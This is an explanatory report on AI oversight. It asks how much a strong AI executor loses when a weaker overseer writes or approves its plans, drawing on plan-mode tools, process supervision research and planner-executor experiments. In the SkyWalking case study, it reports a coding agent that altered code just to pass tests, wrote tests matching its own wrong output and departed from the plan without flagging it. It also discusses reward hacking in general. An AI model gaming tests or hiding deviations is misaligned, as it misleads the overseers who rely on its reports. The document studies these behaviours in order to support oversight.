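# How much a strong AI executor loses when a weaker overseer writes or approves its plans

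## Planners, overseers and executors

An AI system that takes on a long task often works from a plan, a description of how to do the task that is settled before work starts. A plan can be a one-line hint or a full list of sub-tasks. The planner is the person or model that writes the plan, and the executor is the model that carries it out. The overseer is the person or model with authority over the plan, either because they write it or because work cannot begin until they accept it. The overseer may be worse at the task than the executor, and a strong executor can then produce poorer work than it would have with no plan.

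Suppose a company wants to move its billing software from Python to TypeScript. It has a strong coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run tests by itself, and a junior engineer who is responsible for the change. The engineer writes a plan that tells the agent to translate the files one at a time, keep the old structure and run the tests after each file. But Python lets a function accept any object that has the right methods, while TypeScript requires the programmer to declare the shape of the object. Nobody wrote those shapes down, and an agent working alone might have spent its first hours reading the whole codebase to recover them. The engineer didn't think of this, so the plan omits it and the agent runs into the problem one file at a time.

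Or suppose the agent writes the plan, including the extra step, and the engineer must approve it. She only has to understand why the step is worth several hours without any translated code. She may well understand this, but she may also cut the step because she sees it as a delay.

Her hesitation would be reasonable, because experienced people handle this step in different ways. *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two real migrations. Jarred Sumner, who moved Bun, a million-line project, from Zig to Rust, listed the awkward gaps between the two languages before translation began. Mike Krieger, who moved a project from Python to TypeScript, translated first and listed the gaps afterwards.

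Sumner also tested his plan, a rulebook for translation, in a way that comes close to measuring how much a plan worsens the executor's work. One agent translated three files by the rulebook, another translated three files as a senior Rust engineer would, and a third turned the differences into new rules. The trial exposed two critical problems that would otherwise have spread across 1,448 files.

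### Writing a plan and recognising one

The engineer is the plan's author in the first version of the billing story and its approver in the second. An author has to think of a good plan, while an approver only has to recognise one. With the engineer as author, the executor is limited to plans she can think of. With her as approver, it can use any plan it thinks of that she will accept, which could be a much larger set.

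Commercial coding tools mostly have the overseer approve the plan rather than write it, in a feature called "plan mode". In Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a training lesson for engineers, the agent can read the code but cannot edit any file until an engineer accepts its plan. JetBrains' *Plan Mode* describes a similar arrangement for the company's coding agent, Junie, in which the user reads the design and challenges its assumptions before letting the agent build it.

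The sample plan in Anthropic's lesson is for a web panel where customers check the status of a claim. According to one line, the service behind the panel accepts only 50 requests per second, so the panel must keep a local copy of the answers. An engineer who didn't know about the limit could not have written that line, but she could probably confirm it in a few minutes. If the agent had left the line out, she would have approved the plan just as readily. Approval lets the overseer use knowledge that only the executor has, as long as the executor writes it down, but it does much less to catch omissions.

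Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in formal problems, sports, consumer products and most jobs. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to plans and holds that judging a plan is easier than producing and executing one. However, most of Leike's everyday examples let the judge see something finished, such as the score of a match or a phone that has already been built. Someone approving a plan has nothing to run yet, and Leike leaves open whether judging code is still easier than writing it when the judge is not allowed to run it. His example of nutritional supplements may be a closer analogy, because shoppers cannot tell whether a supplement works without laboratory equipment, and the market fills up with bad ones.

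A plan is legible to an overseer if she can judge its merit from the plan and its explanation, before seeing any results. Legibility therefore depends on the reader. The billing plan might be legible to a senior architect and opaque to the junior engineer, and under Anthropic's lesson, higher-risk changes go to a technical lead or an architect. The lesson's advice to engineers is also to keep revising until a colleague who never saw the conversation could implement the change from the plan alone. That is a good test of whether a plan is complete, but a colleague could pass it without being able to tell whether the plan is the best one for the task.

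Companies divided decisions this way long before they had AI agents. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) split a decision into four steps: initiation (proposing what to do), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation and monitoring. They observe that firms usually give initiation and implementation to the same people, and that in large organisations others ratify and monitor. Part of their explanation is that people close to the work have detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on, so it is more efficient to let them make the proposals.

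Having the overseer approve plans follows that division. If the overseer writes the plans instead, initiation moves away from the party that knows most about the work, which is some reason to expect the executor to lose more when a weaker overseer writes its plans than when one approves them. This is only an analogy, because Fama and Jensen were concerned with managers whose interests differ from the owners', and their theory doesn't establish that a less able approver picks the right proposals.

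### Advisory and binding plans

How much a poor plan hurts also depends on whether the executor can depart from it. With an advisory plan, the executor also receives the original task and may deviate from the plan. A binding plan fixes what the executor does, for instance because the executor receives only the sub-tasks and not the original task.

Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, made a similar distinction between two views of how an agent uses a plan. On the "plan-as-program" view, the agent runs the plan as a computer runs code, and if something goes wrong it stops and hands control back to the planner. On the "plan-as-communication" view, a plan is more like directions from a friend, one resource among several for deciding what to do next. The program view assumes, in their words, that "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb". When the overseer is weak and the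 executor is strong, that assumption is backwards, and their advice that a plan should not prejudge decisions better left to the executor applies even more strongly.

Agre and Chapman give the example of someone going to the kitchen to fetch a pen. A closed kitchen door is a contingency, and a pen lying on a desk just outside the kitchen is an opportunity. A contingency is usually noticed because the next step fails. They point out that opportunities are harder to test for because they are less obtrusive. Part of the loss from a binding plan can therefore go unnoticed. If the agent walks past the pen on the desk and brings back the one from the kitchen, the job still counts as a success.

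Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PEAR*, tested systems in which the plan is fairly binding. The planner breaks a user's request into sub-tasks, and the executor carries them out by calling software tools. On 84 office-style tasks in banking, travel, messaging and calendar work, using a weak model as the planner lowered success more than using one as the executor. A memory of earlier steps also helped the planner a lot but the executor hardly at all. The two results are consistent, since the planner makes most of the decisions in such a system. But this planner could check the current state after each round and plan again, so the experiment is better evidence about which model should make the decisions than about the effect of a plan that is written once and never revised.

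Anthropic's advice on migrations is consistent with this. It recommends reserving the largest model for reviewing and for writing the rules that other agents will follow, and using smaller models for the bulk translation. A weak planner over a strong executor is the reverse of what an engineer would choose for performance alone.

In real projects, plans are often somewhere between advisory and binding. When a rule in the Bun migration was bad, someone amended it and agents regenerated the files it had touched, and nobody patched the translated code by hand to get around it. In plan mode, an engineer who lets the work depart from the plan is supposed to update the plan in the same commit (a saved set of changes), so the project's plan may later differ from the one she approved.

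Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* (2026) describes even looser control. The maintainer of a nine-year-old monitoring platform directed AI agents through a rewrite of about 77,000 lines in five weeks. When the main agent ran into something that conflicted with the plan, it tended to improvise without flagging the problem. The maintainer got used to cancelling the task, correcting the plan and starting again. The human was the better designer in that project, and the agent's departures from the plan did damage, but they might have helped if the plan had come from someone who understood the code less well than the agent did.

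Experiments with advisory plans can be hard to interpret. If a strong executor does nearly as well with a weak model's plan as it does alone, the plan may have been good, or the executor may have ignored it.

### Why anyone would accept a loss

Instead of writing or approving plans, an overseer could let the agent work however it likes and judge only the results. This risks reward hacking, in which the agent scores well through behaviour the designer did not want. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards whatever earned more.

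Something very similar happens when finished agents work against tests. In the SkyWalking rewrite, the agent sometimes changed code in unreasonable ways just to make tests pass. It also wrote tests whose expected answers matched its own wrong output, so that everything looked correct. A second AI model, acting as a reviewer, caught some of these. The account comes from one maintainer, who gives no count of how often this happened. Even with more than 1,290 automatic comparisons between the old and new engines, the maintainer still found it necessary to review how the code worked as well as what it produced.

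The remedy relevant to plans is process-based supervision, which trains or selects a system on its individual steps, instead of outcome-based supervision, which does so on its final result. *The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation that argued for supervising process, gives the example of an AI business adviser that could learn either from decisions that turned out to be profitable or from decisions that looked good to a human supervisor in advance. Judging decisions in advance leaves no outcome measure for the system to game. It also works when outcomes arrive too late to be useful, as with a forecast of a vaccine's effects over decades.

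*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school arithmetic. A model that imitated human-written solutions step by step got 22.3% of final answers wrong, nearly the same as the 23.5% for a model that learned from final answers alone. But human raters found at least one faulty step behind 19.8% of the second model's correct answers, compared with 11.4% of the first's. The raters disagreed a good deal, so the size of that difference is uncertain. In one case the outcome-trained model correctly answered that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but its reasoning included the statement that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

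So on these problems, judging the process did not make final answers worse, and it probably improved the reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a stronger result for mathematics. Reward models, which score other models' solutions, did better with process supervision at every quantity of data they tried. In that comparison, a large model judged solutions written by a small one, which is the reverse of a weak overseer judging a stronger model's work.

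Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that an outcome-based system can improve the layout of a computer chip using measurements such as power consumption and area, whereas someone supervising the process step by step would need detailed expert knowledge of chip layout. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) favours process supervision, but predicted that outcome-based training would eventually "crush" it on performance unless the infrastructure for supervising process improved.

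Farquhar and colleagues knowingly accept this kind of loss. Their training method, MONA, rewards an agent for steps that an overseer expects to be useful, so that the agent learns only strategies that human experts can understand. They concede that such an agent will miss very good incomprehensible strategies as well as harmful ones.

Two questions remain. The first is how much of its ability a strong executor loses when a weaker overseer writes its plan, and how much when the overseer must approve it. The second is whether the loss falls on the best strategies in particular, and an average can hide whether it does. An average loss of five points might mean slightly worse work on every task, which many organisations would gladly accept in exchange for some assurance about what their agents are doing. It might also mean no loss on routine work and a complete loss on the few tasks where the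 executor had found something its overseer would never have thought of. An overseer who writes the plan cannot include such an idea, but one who approves it can still let the idea through if the executor manages to explain it.

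## How to measure the capability that is lost

For a given task and executor, V(p) is the executor's average result when it works from plan p. The result might be the share of tests that pass or the number of files translated correctly. V depends on the executor as well as the plan, since a one-line hint can be enough for a strong model but useless to a weak one. V also differs less between good and bad plans when the plan is only advisory.

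Because V is an average, the plan with the highest V is not always the one most likely to score highest. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI agents that must choose between computer programs before running them, gives an example. One program always scores 0.6. The other scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise, so it scores higher than the first slightly more than half the time but averages only 0.31. A reviewer who picks the plan that will probably score higher would wrongly choose the second program.

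### Exclusion loss and choice loss

Of all the plans that could exist for a task, an overseer will write or accept only some. Call those the acceptable plans. The best of them sets the plan ceiling, and the total loss splits at that point:

V(best plan of all) − V(plan used) = [V(best plan of all) − V(best acceptable plan)] + [V(best acceptable plan) − V(plan used)]

The first bracket is the exclusion loss and the second is the choice loss. Neither can be negative.

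In the billing migration, suppose the best possible plan gets 95% of the files right, the best plan the junior engineer would accept gets 90%, and the plan she actually chooses gets 80%. She has lost 15 points, 5 through exclusion and 10 through choice. If she got better at judging the plans she already finds acceptable, she could recover the 10 points but none of the 5.

When the overseer writes the plan, both losses depend on her. When she approves plans instead, the exclusion loss should shrink, as long as she would accept anything she could have written herself. The choice loss depends on who chooses. If the executor can roughly predict what she will accept and submits the best plan that qualifies, there is almost no choice loss, and nearly all of the remaining loss is exclusion loss. If it submits ten plans and asks her to pick, the choice depends on her judgement, and she may end up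 with a worse plan even though picking from ten looks like extra control.

An overseer can approve a plan that is not legible to her, meaning one she cannot judge. This removes the exclusion loss, but also most of the reason for having her review the plan. The calculations below assume an overseer who approves only legible plans.

### The share of the gap kept

Experiments can't directly measure the V of the best possible plan, so they have to compare results that can be observed. The usual measure comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023), which trained strong models on answers supplied by weak ones. The paper recorded three scores: the weak model's, the strong model's after training on the weak model's answers, and the strong model's after training on correct answers, which was treated as a ceiling. The "performance gap recovered" is the fraction of the gap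 between the weak score and the ceiling that the weakly supervised model closes. With the paper's simplest method, this fraction was often above 50% for the largest models on standard language tasks, but only about 10% for predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer.

The same fraction works for plans without any training. The share of the gap kept is the strong model's lead over the weak model's solo score when it follows the weak model's plan, divided by its lead when it works alone. If the weak model scores 40 alone, and the strong model scores 60 alone and 55 with the weak model's plan, the share is 15/20, or 0.75. The share could exceed 1, since a weak plan might remind the strong model of something it would otherwise miss. It could also be negative, if a binding plan is bad enough to push the strong model's score below the weak model's.

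The result also depends on whether the strong model, when working alone, starts with no plan or writes its own plan and follows it. Suppose it scores 60 with no plan, 70 with its own plan and 58 with the weak model's plan, while the weak model still scores 40. The share is then 18/20, or 0.9, against the no-plan baseline and 18/30, or 0.6, against the own-plan baseline. The no-plan figure overstates how well the weak model plans, because it includes the benefit of having any plan at all.

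To measure the capability lost by using a weak author instead of a strong one, an experimenter should compare plans of the same format and length, one from each author. Someone deciding whether to use a weak planner at all should instead compare the executor's performance under the weak planner's plan with its performance on its own. The executor can do better on its own than with even the strong author's plan, because planning sometimes hurts performance. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to work on the training problem that Burns and colleagues posed. They report from preliminary experiments that workflows prescribed by people often made the agents perform worse.

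Burns and colleagues ran into a version of the baseline problem on chess puzzles, where strong models trained by much weaker ones sometimes did worse than the same models without that training. The performance gap recovered cannot show this, because neither end of the gap is the untrained strong model's score. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a second ratio, which compares the weakly supervised model with a strong model trained on whatever correct labels are available. If that ratio is below 1, the weak supervision was wasted effort. For plans, the simplest safeguard is to report the strong model's unaided score, both with and without its own plan, next to the share.

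The share is less reliable when the models are close in ability, because the gap between their scores is the denominator. With a gap of two points, an error of one point in the executor's score changes the share by 0.5. A high share on one test also may not carry over to other settings. The agents that Wen and colleagues ran reached a share of 0.97 on a chat-preference dataset, where the best method tuned by people had reached 0.23. But when the researchers used one of the agents' better methods in Anthropic's production training, it gained half a point, which was within the noise.

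The share also leaves out plans that neither model would find. It measures loss relative to the strong model's own performance, and the strong model's plan may fall well short of the best one.

### One reviewer and ten plans

A toy model gives a rough sense of the size of the choice loss. Suppose an executor writes ten plans whose quality follows a normal distribution. A perfect reviewer would always choose the best of the ten, which would on average be 1.54 standard deviations better than the average plan, according to a University of Washington table of normal order statistics.

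Now suppose that the reviewer's scores correlate only 0.5 with true quality. Her favourite plan still has the highest of ten scores, about 1.54 standard deviations above average, but its expected quality is only half as far above average, at 0.77. In general, the expected quality of the top-scored item equals the average plus the correlation times the expected top score, in standard deviations, a rule that *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) credits to David and Galambos. The choice loss here is 1.54 − 0.77 = 0.77, half of what a perfect reviewer would have gained.

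A reviewer whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the plans' true quality is passable, ranking two random plans correctly two times in three. This assumes that scores and quality are jointly normal, in which case the chance of a correct ranking is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. The formula converts between correlation and pairwise accuracy, the measure that experiments on advance review usually report.

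Showing the reviewer more plans helps only a little. Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, notes that the expected best of n normal draws never exceeds the square root of 2 ln n, which grows very slowly. Our reviewer would need well over 500 plans to do as well as a perfect reviewer with ten. By the same kind of calculation, Lee and colleagues find that a judge who is right on 61.5% of pairs needs 907 candidates to match a judge who is right on 79.4% and sees eight. As the list grows, the plan our reviewer picks keeps getting better, but for any correlation below 1 it is less and less likely to be the best plan on the list.

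Thinking harder can help an overseer, up to a point. Lee and colleagues prove that a judge who uses only the information it already has cannot beat the best decision that information supports, however long it reasons. To do better, it needs new evidence, for instance from running part of the plan on a small sample. An overseer who reviews plans in advance may learn more from a short trial, like the three-file test in the Bun migration, than from another hour of reading.

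Most overseers see one plan and decide whether it is good enough, rather than ranking ten. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, show that this can mislead anyone who measures reviewers. Scaling up the errors in a reviewer's judgement can raise the average quality of the plans she accepts if she applies a fixed standard, but never if she must accept a fixed fraction of plans. With independent, normally distributed errors, the average rises when a perfect reviewer would accept more than about 80% of plans. The noisy reviewer then rejects many plans that are just above the standard. These plans were acceptable but below the average of the accepted group, so rejecting them raises the average even though it discards useful work. An engineer who approves nearly everything her agent proposes is in this range, and a study that looks only at approved plans could rate a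 careless reviewer above a careful one.

### What a rule against illegible plans costs

The exclusion loss needs a different calculation. Suppose the executor can find 1,000 candidate plans, again with normally distributed quality, and the overseer can judge only the most legible 100. If she picks the best of those 100 without error, any loss comes from exclusion alone. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the integral for the expected best of any number of draws. The expected best is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean for 1,000 plans and 2.51 for 100.

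If legibility is unrelated to quality, discarding nine plans in ten lowers plan quality by 0.73 standard deviations, which is less than the loss from the reviewer's choice among ten plans.

If legibility correlates at −0.5 with quality, meaning better plans tend to be harder to follow, the loss is much larger. The average legible plan is then 0.88 standard deviations worse than the average plan overall, by the formula Lu and Smits use for the average of a selected group. The best of the hundred scores about 1.3. With a correlation of +0.5, it still scores about 3.1, so almost no quality is lost under the rule.

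| Plans the overseer will consider | Correlation of legibility with quality | Expected quality of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | any | 3.24 |
| The most legible 100 | +0.5 | about 3.1 |
| The most legible 100 | 0 | 2.51 |
| The most legible 100 | −0.5 | about 1.3 |
| The most legible 10 | 0 | 1.54 |

As the last row shows, an overseer who can follow 10% of plans but tends to miss the good ones does worse than one who can follow only 1% but misses plans at random. Whether requiring plans the overseer can follow systematically excludes the best strategies therefore depends mainly on how a plan's quality correlates with how easy it is for the overseer to follow. That correlation could plausibly go either way, since a plan may be hard to follow because it uses knowledge the overseer lacks or because its author was confused.

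If legibility is unrelated to quality and the overseer's scores correlate 0.5 with quality among the hundred legible plans, the plan she chooses has a quality of about 1.25. She loses 0.73 because the illegible plans are excluded, and another 1.25 because she chooses imperfectly among the legible ones.

All of this assumes a normal distribution, which has few extreme values. On some tasks, a few plans may be far better than the rest. If the chance that a plan is at least k times as good as the worst one is 1/k², keeping a random tenth of a long list cuts the value of the best available plan to roughly a third of what it was, even without a negative correlation.

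### When every sub-task goes well and the whole does not

Binding plans usually have parts, and dividing a task into parts can make the result worse even if the executor does each part perfectly. This problem has been studied in hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a programmer divides a problem into sub-tasks and a program learns to do each one. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich calls a way of behaving hierarchically optimal if it earns the most reward possible within the given division into sub-tasks. A weaker condition, recursive optimality, requires only that the behaviour in each sub-task be the best one for that sub-task, given how the smaller sub-tasks below it behave.

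He illustrates the difference with a robot that must get from the left room of a maze to a goal in the right room in as few moves as possible. Two doors join the rooms. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. The programmer defines two sub-tasks, "exit the left room" and "go to the goal". Suppose the robot starts 1 move from the lower door and 3 from the upper one. The lower door is the quickest exit, so a robot that does each sub-task perfectly takes 1 + 6 = 7 moves. It would have taken only 3 + 2 = 5 moves through the upper door.

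A more capable robot would not help, because it would find the lower door just as reliably. Dietterich's remedy is to assign each door a value in the exit sub-task, −2 for the upper and −6 for the lower, so that the best way to do the sub-task is also best for the whole task. But he concedes that in practice the programmer must guess these values, and a weak planner is unlikely to guess them well. The problem doesn't arise when a sub-task can end in only one way, but "write the database module" can end in thousands of ways, and some of them make the next sub-task much harder.

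An executor can work out the value of each door for itself if it knows the final destination, but not if it receives only sub-tasks. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes fixing this in the same family of methods by making the relevant facts about the wider task an input to the sub-task. In this report's terms, that makes a binding plan more advisory.

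The damage can be worse than two extra moves. Dietterich also considers a robot that can move west, with a plan that counts the right-hand sub-task as finished when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. The programmer defined the left-hand sub-task in much the same way. From most positions in the right room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot walks back into the left room, exits it again, and repeats this forever, completing both sub-tasks each time.

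Programmers accept these risks because a sub-task solved without regard to its context is easier to learn and can be reused in many tasks. It is presumably also easier for a human overseer to check.

### Approving an outline

An overseer might try to avoid all this by approving only an outline and leaving the details to the executor. This is safe if the executor can always fill in the outline. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, studied when that holds for planning programs that solve a simplified version of a problem first and add the details later. Such a hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever the full problem has a solution, every solution to the simplified version can be filled in to solve the full problem without being changed.

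They found that real hierarchies often lack the property. "Translate the files one at a time and run the tests after each" is a sensible outline for the billing migration, but it may be impossible to carry out if two files depend on each other. The executor then has to ask the engineer for a new outline or quietly depart from the one she approved.

Bacchus and Yang model this with a probability p that a plan at one level of detail can be refined to the next, and a number B of possible refinements for each plan. The result depends heavily on p. If B is 2 and p is 0.8, their formula gives an outline that passes the first check a 94% chance of leading to an unbroken chain of five more refinable plans. If p is 0.5, the chance is 40%, and it keeps falling towards zero as levels are added. In experiments with two planning programs, outlines saved effort only in hierarchies where most of them could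 be refined, and sometimes increased it in other hierarchies.

The same paper has a more encouraging result for the type of hierarchy it mainly covers, where an outline ignores some of the conditions that a detailed plan must meet. In such a hierarchy, every complete solution has a valid outline at every level, so asking for an outline excludes no solution. The loss comes from committing to one outline before anybody knows whether it works, and a team can reduce it by making outlines easy to revise. However, these results only concern whether a plan can be completed, and an outline that can be completed may still lead to mediocre work.

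### A guarantee for overseers who can see value

*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) proves a result that seems very encouraging for approval. A principal (the overseer) asks an agent (the executor) to search for a solution. The agent looks at n random candidates and proposes one, and the principal sees only that one. Each candidate has one value for the principal and possibly a different value for the agent. The principal's only control is to announce in advance what she will accept.

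If the overseer sets a suitable minimum on a proposal's value to her, she can expect at least half of what she would get by examining all n candidates herself and choosing her favourite. This holds however badly the agent's interests conflict with hers. If her values and the agent's are independent and continuous, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, about 63%.

The guarantee of one half comes from setting the bar so that there is an even chance that at least one candidate clears it. Half the time a candidate does, and she gets at least the value of the bar. For any candidate above the bar, there is at least an even chance that no other candidate clears it, and then the agent has to submit that candidate, whatever its own preference. So she also gets, on average, at least half of whatever the best candidate is worth beyond the bar. Together, these two amounts are at least half the expected value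 of the best candidate.

She needs to know how many candidates the agent examined, because the right bar depends on n, but she doesn't need to know what the agent wants. Kleinberg and Kleinberg also show that more elaborate arrangements, such as asking for several proposals, do no better for her than accepting or rejecting a single one. The guarantee weakens when investigating a candidate has a cost. *Delegated Pandora's box* (2022) constructs such cases in which her share shrinks towards zero as the number of options grows, even when the agent breaks every tie in her favour.

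The guarantee that the principal keeps half the value of the best candidate assumes that she knows what a proposal is worth to her when she sees it. A weak overseer, such as a junior engineer, applies her bar to an estimate, which in the worst case is unrelated to the true value. Suppose values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the agent's preferences are unrelated to hers. Her bar then doesn't select better proposals, so she gets 1 on average. The best of 1,000 candidates is worth about 7.5 on average, so she keeps 13% instead of half, and her share shrinks as the agent searches more candidates. If the agent prefers proposals that are bad for her, she gets even less.

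Kleinberg and Kleinberg's theorem also concerns a different loss, the one a principal suffers because the agent wants something else, and the bar protects her from it. If a strong executor wants exactly what its overseer wants and knows more, she would do best to accept its first proposal. Any bar she sets on a poor estimate can then only hurt her.

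## Weaker models writing plans for stronger ones

In a handful of experiments, a weak model wrote the plan and a stronger one carried it out. The stronger model nearly always did worse than it would have done by itself. The loss was a fraction of a point for some pairs of coding models and about 30 points on one set of office tasks. This difference probably depends partly on how strictly the executor had to follow the plan, but the experiments differ in so many other ways that it is hard to say how much.

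### Two sentences of advice on a maths problem

In *Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried every combination of three models as planner and executor on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. They told the planner to act as a maths coach and explain in one or two sentences how to solve the problem. The executor received both the problem and the advice, so the plan was advisory. The strongest model was GPT-4o-mini, and the other two were Llama-3B and Llama-1B, open models with about 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. All three date from 2024 and are weak by current standards.

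GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with no plan, 76.2% with its own plans, 70.6% with Llama-3B's plans and 69.6% with Llama-1B's. Llama-1B solves only 25.2% by itself, so GPT-4o-mini kept (69.6 − 25.2) / (73.8 − 25.2), or 91%, of its lead over Llama-1B when it used Llama-1B's plans. The 4.2-point drop from no plan to Llama-1B's plans amounts to 21 problems. The drop is probably real, because GPT-4o-mini's score without a plan had a standard deviation of only 0.93 points across five runs.

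Llama-3B did much worse with the same planner. It solved 42.8% of the problems with no plan and 32.8% with Llama-1B's plans, so it kept only 43% of the gap. Its own plans also lowered its score, to 37.6%. About half of the ten-point loss therefore came from having a plan at all, and the other half from having Llama-1B write it.

GPT-4o-mini lost about 6% of its correct answers when given Llama-1B's advice, and Llama-3B lost 23%. This is a little surprising, because GPT-4o-mini solves many hard problems that Llama-3B cannot, and Llama-1B's advice is presumably worse on hard problems. If both executors had followed the advice equally, GPT-4o-mini should have lost the larger proportion. It probably ignored some of the bad advice or recovered from it, but it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

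Lee and colleagues also found that a plan can help more when it contains less. When Llama-1B wrote itself a guideline on how to solve each problem, it scored 23.2%, slightly below its score with no plan. When it wrote one sentence stating the problem's goal, it scored 30.2%. In one of the paper's examples, six cars queue in three lanes at a red light, and the task is to count the arrangements that leave no lane empty. The guideline prescribes a method of counting, while the goal only restates the problem and so can't send the executor towards the wrong method. The experiment didn't give a weak model's goals to a stronger executor, which would have been an interesting test because a weak overseer can often say what she wants more reliably than how to get it.

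### Plans for short programs

In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with more recent models. The planner wrote no code, only a short numbered plan covering data structures, edge cases and the order of operations. The coder received both the original problem and the plan, so these plans were also advisory. The test used 175 problems from LiveCodeBench, which ask for a complete program, and 217 from Code2Bench, which ask for a single function.

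Each planner wrote three plans for every problem. The researchers gave all three, good or bad, to every coder and averaged the results. Planners and coders both ran without thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers.

Their main finding is that planning and coding can be split between different models fairly well. They grouped models of similar size or standing and tried every pairing within each group. In 27 of the 44 pairings of two different models, the coder did at least as well as it did with its own plans. But this count includes both weaker and stronger planners. If we rank the models by their scores with no plan, the planner was weaker than the coder in 20 pairings, stronger in 20, and tied with it in four. The coder matched or beat its self-planned score in 15 of the 20 pairings with a stronger planner and in 10 of the 20 with a weaker one.

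The figure of 10 out of 20 makes weak planners look better than they were, because it compares their plans with the coders' own plans, which often led to bad scores. Compared with using no plan, a weaker model's plans lowered the coder's score in 18 of the 20 pairings, left it unchanged in one and raised it in one. The paper's tests of coder size add three more pairings with a weaker planner, and the plans lowered the score in two of them.

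Most of the losses were small. The average loss over the 20 pairings was about 2 points, and in 11 of them the coder lost less than a point (about two problems) or nothing. Wang and colleagues ran each coder only once without a plan, so a difference that small in a single pairing means very little. The consistency across pairings is more convincing, although it is weaker evidence than 18 out of 20 independent results would be, because several pairings share the same plans and the same no-plan scores.

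Good plans changed scores much more than bad ones did. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 27.4% of the LiveCodeBench problems with no plan and about as many with plans from several smaller models. With plans from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, it solved 53.5%, which shows that the model was using its plans. A weak plan may do little damage here because the problem statement contains everything the model needs, and a coder that gains nothing from the plan can still write the program it would have written without one.

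The stronger models lost more. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 65.7% with no plan and 60.0% with plans from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scores 53.7% alone. Qwen3.8-27B fell from 58.3% to 50.9% with plans from its predecessor, Qwen3.5-27B, which scores 46.9%. The two executors kept 52% and 35% of their lead over the planner, compared with the 91% that GPT-4o-mini kept on maths problems, though they were just as free to depart from their plans.

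DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the largest loss, falling from 65.1% with no plan to 56.6% with plans from V4-Pro, an older and larger model that it outscores on LiveCodeBench. It also scored 56.6% with its own plans, so the whole loss of 8.6 points came from working to a plan rather than from the planner being weaker.

GPT-5.6-Sol shows the opposite pattern on Code2Bench. It scored 36.9% with no plan, 36.1% with V4.1-Flash's plans, and 41.2% with its own plans. Using the weaker planner is therefore only 0.8 points worse than using no plan, but an organisation that already has GPT-5.6-Sol write its own plans would lose 5.1 points by giving that job to V4.1-Flash.

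A model's skill at a task can also differ from its skill at planning it. Without a plan, GPT-5.6-Sol and V4.1-Flash scored within a point of each other on LiveCodeBench, but V4.1-Flash scored 73.0% with GPT-5.6-Sol's plans, 16 points more than with its own. Among the small models, Qwen3-8B is a worse coder than Ministral-3-8B, but Ministral did better with Qwen's plans than with its own.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with one problem, about the smallest and largest elements of every subsequence up to a given length. Qwen and Ministral both failed it when working directly. Qwen's plan was to sort the numbers and count how often each one is the smallest or the largest, which avoids listing the subsequences. Qwen failed to turn this plan into correct code, but Ministral succeeded. Ministral's own plan was more complicated and failed whichever model wrote the code. An overseer who couldn't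 do a task herself may still plan it well, so her benchmark score is an imperfect guide to how much an executor loses by following her plans.

It is hard to know how much of this would hold with thinking mode on. With it off, the plan is the only reasoning the coder has before it starts writing code, which should make plans look more useful than they would be in normal use. But a coder that can't think first is also less likely to detect errors in the plan.

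*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, tested all planner and executor pairings of three models, with plans that stayed fixed during the task. It found that mixed pairs generally beat same-model pairs. That average includes pairs in which the stronger model planned, so it is limited evidence about weaker planners in particular.

### What a plan costs, whoever writes it

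Like V4.1-Flash, models often lost points when given their own plans. Wang and colleagues had a model plan for itself in 28 cases, and the plans lowered its score in 17. Part of the loss under a weak planner therefore comes from having a plan at all, and might also have occurred under a strong planner.

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, tested this loss directly. Ten models answered primary-school maths problems, commonsense questions and harder maths problems. Each model worked with no plan, with a free-text plan it had written itself, and with a plan in the strict format required by CrewAI, a framework for building AI agents. The weaker models often got the format wrong. Qwen-7B broke it on 84.7% of the primary-school maths problems, where it scored 13.0% with no plan, 28.7% with free-text plans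 and 3.4% with CrewAI-format plans.

The three strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, never broke the format, but planning still didn't help them. In 18 comparisons (three models, three sets of questions and two kinds of plan), planning lowered accuracy 12 times, left it unchanged four times and raised it twice, by 0.2 points each time. The average loss was about one point. Repeated runs of some of the models differed by up to 4.1 points on the harder maths problems, so any one of these drops could be chance. The three models scored between 87% and 98% without a plan, which left little room for improvement. On longer tasks, a plan might well help.

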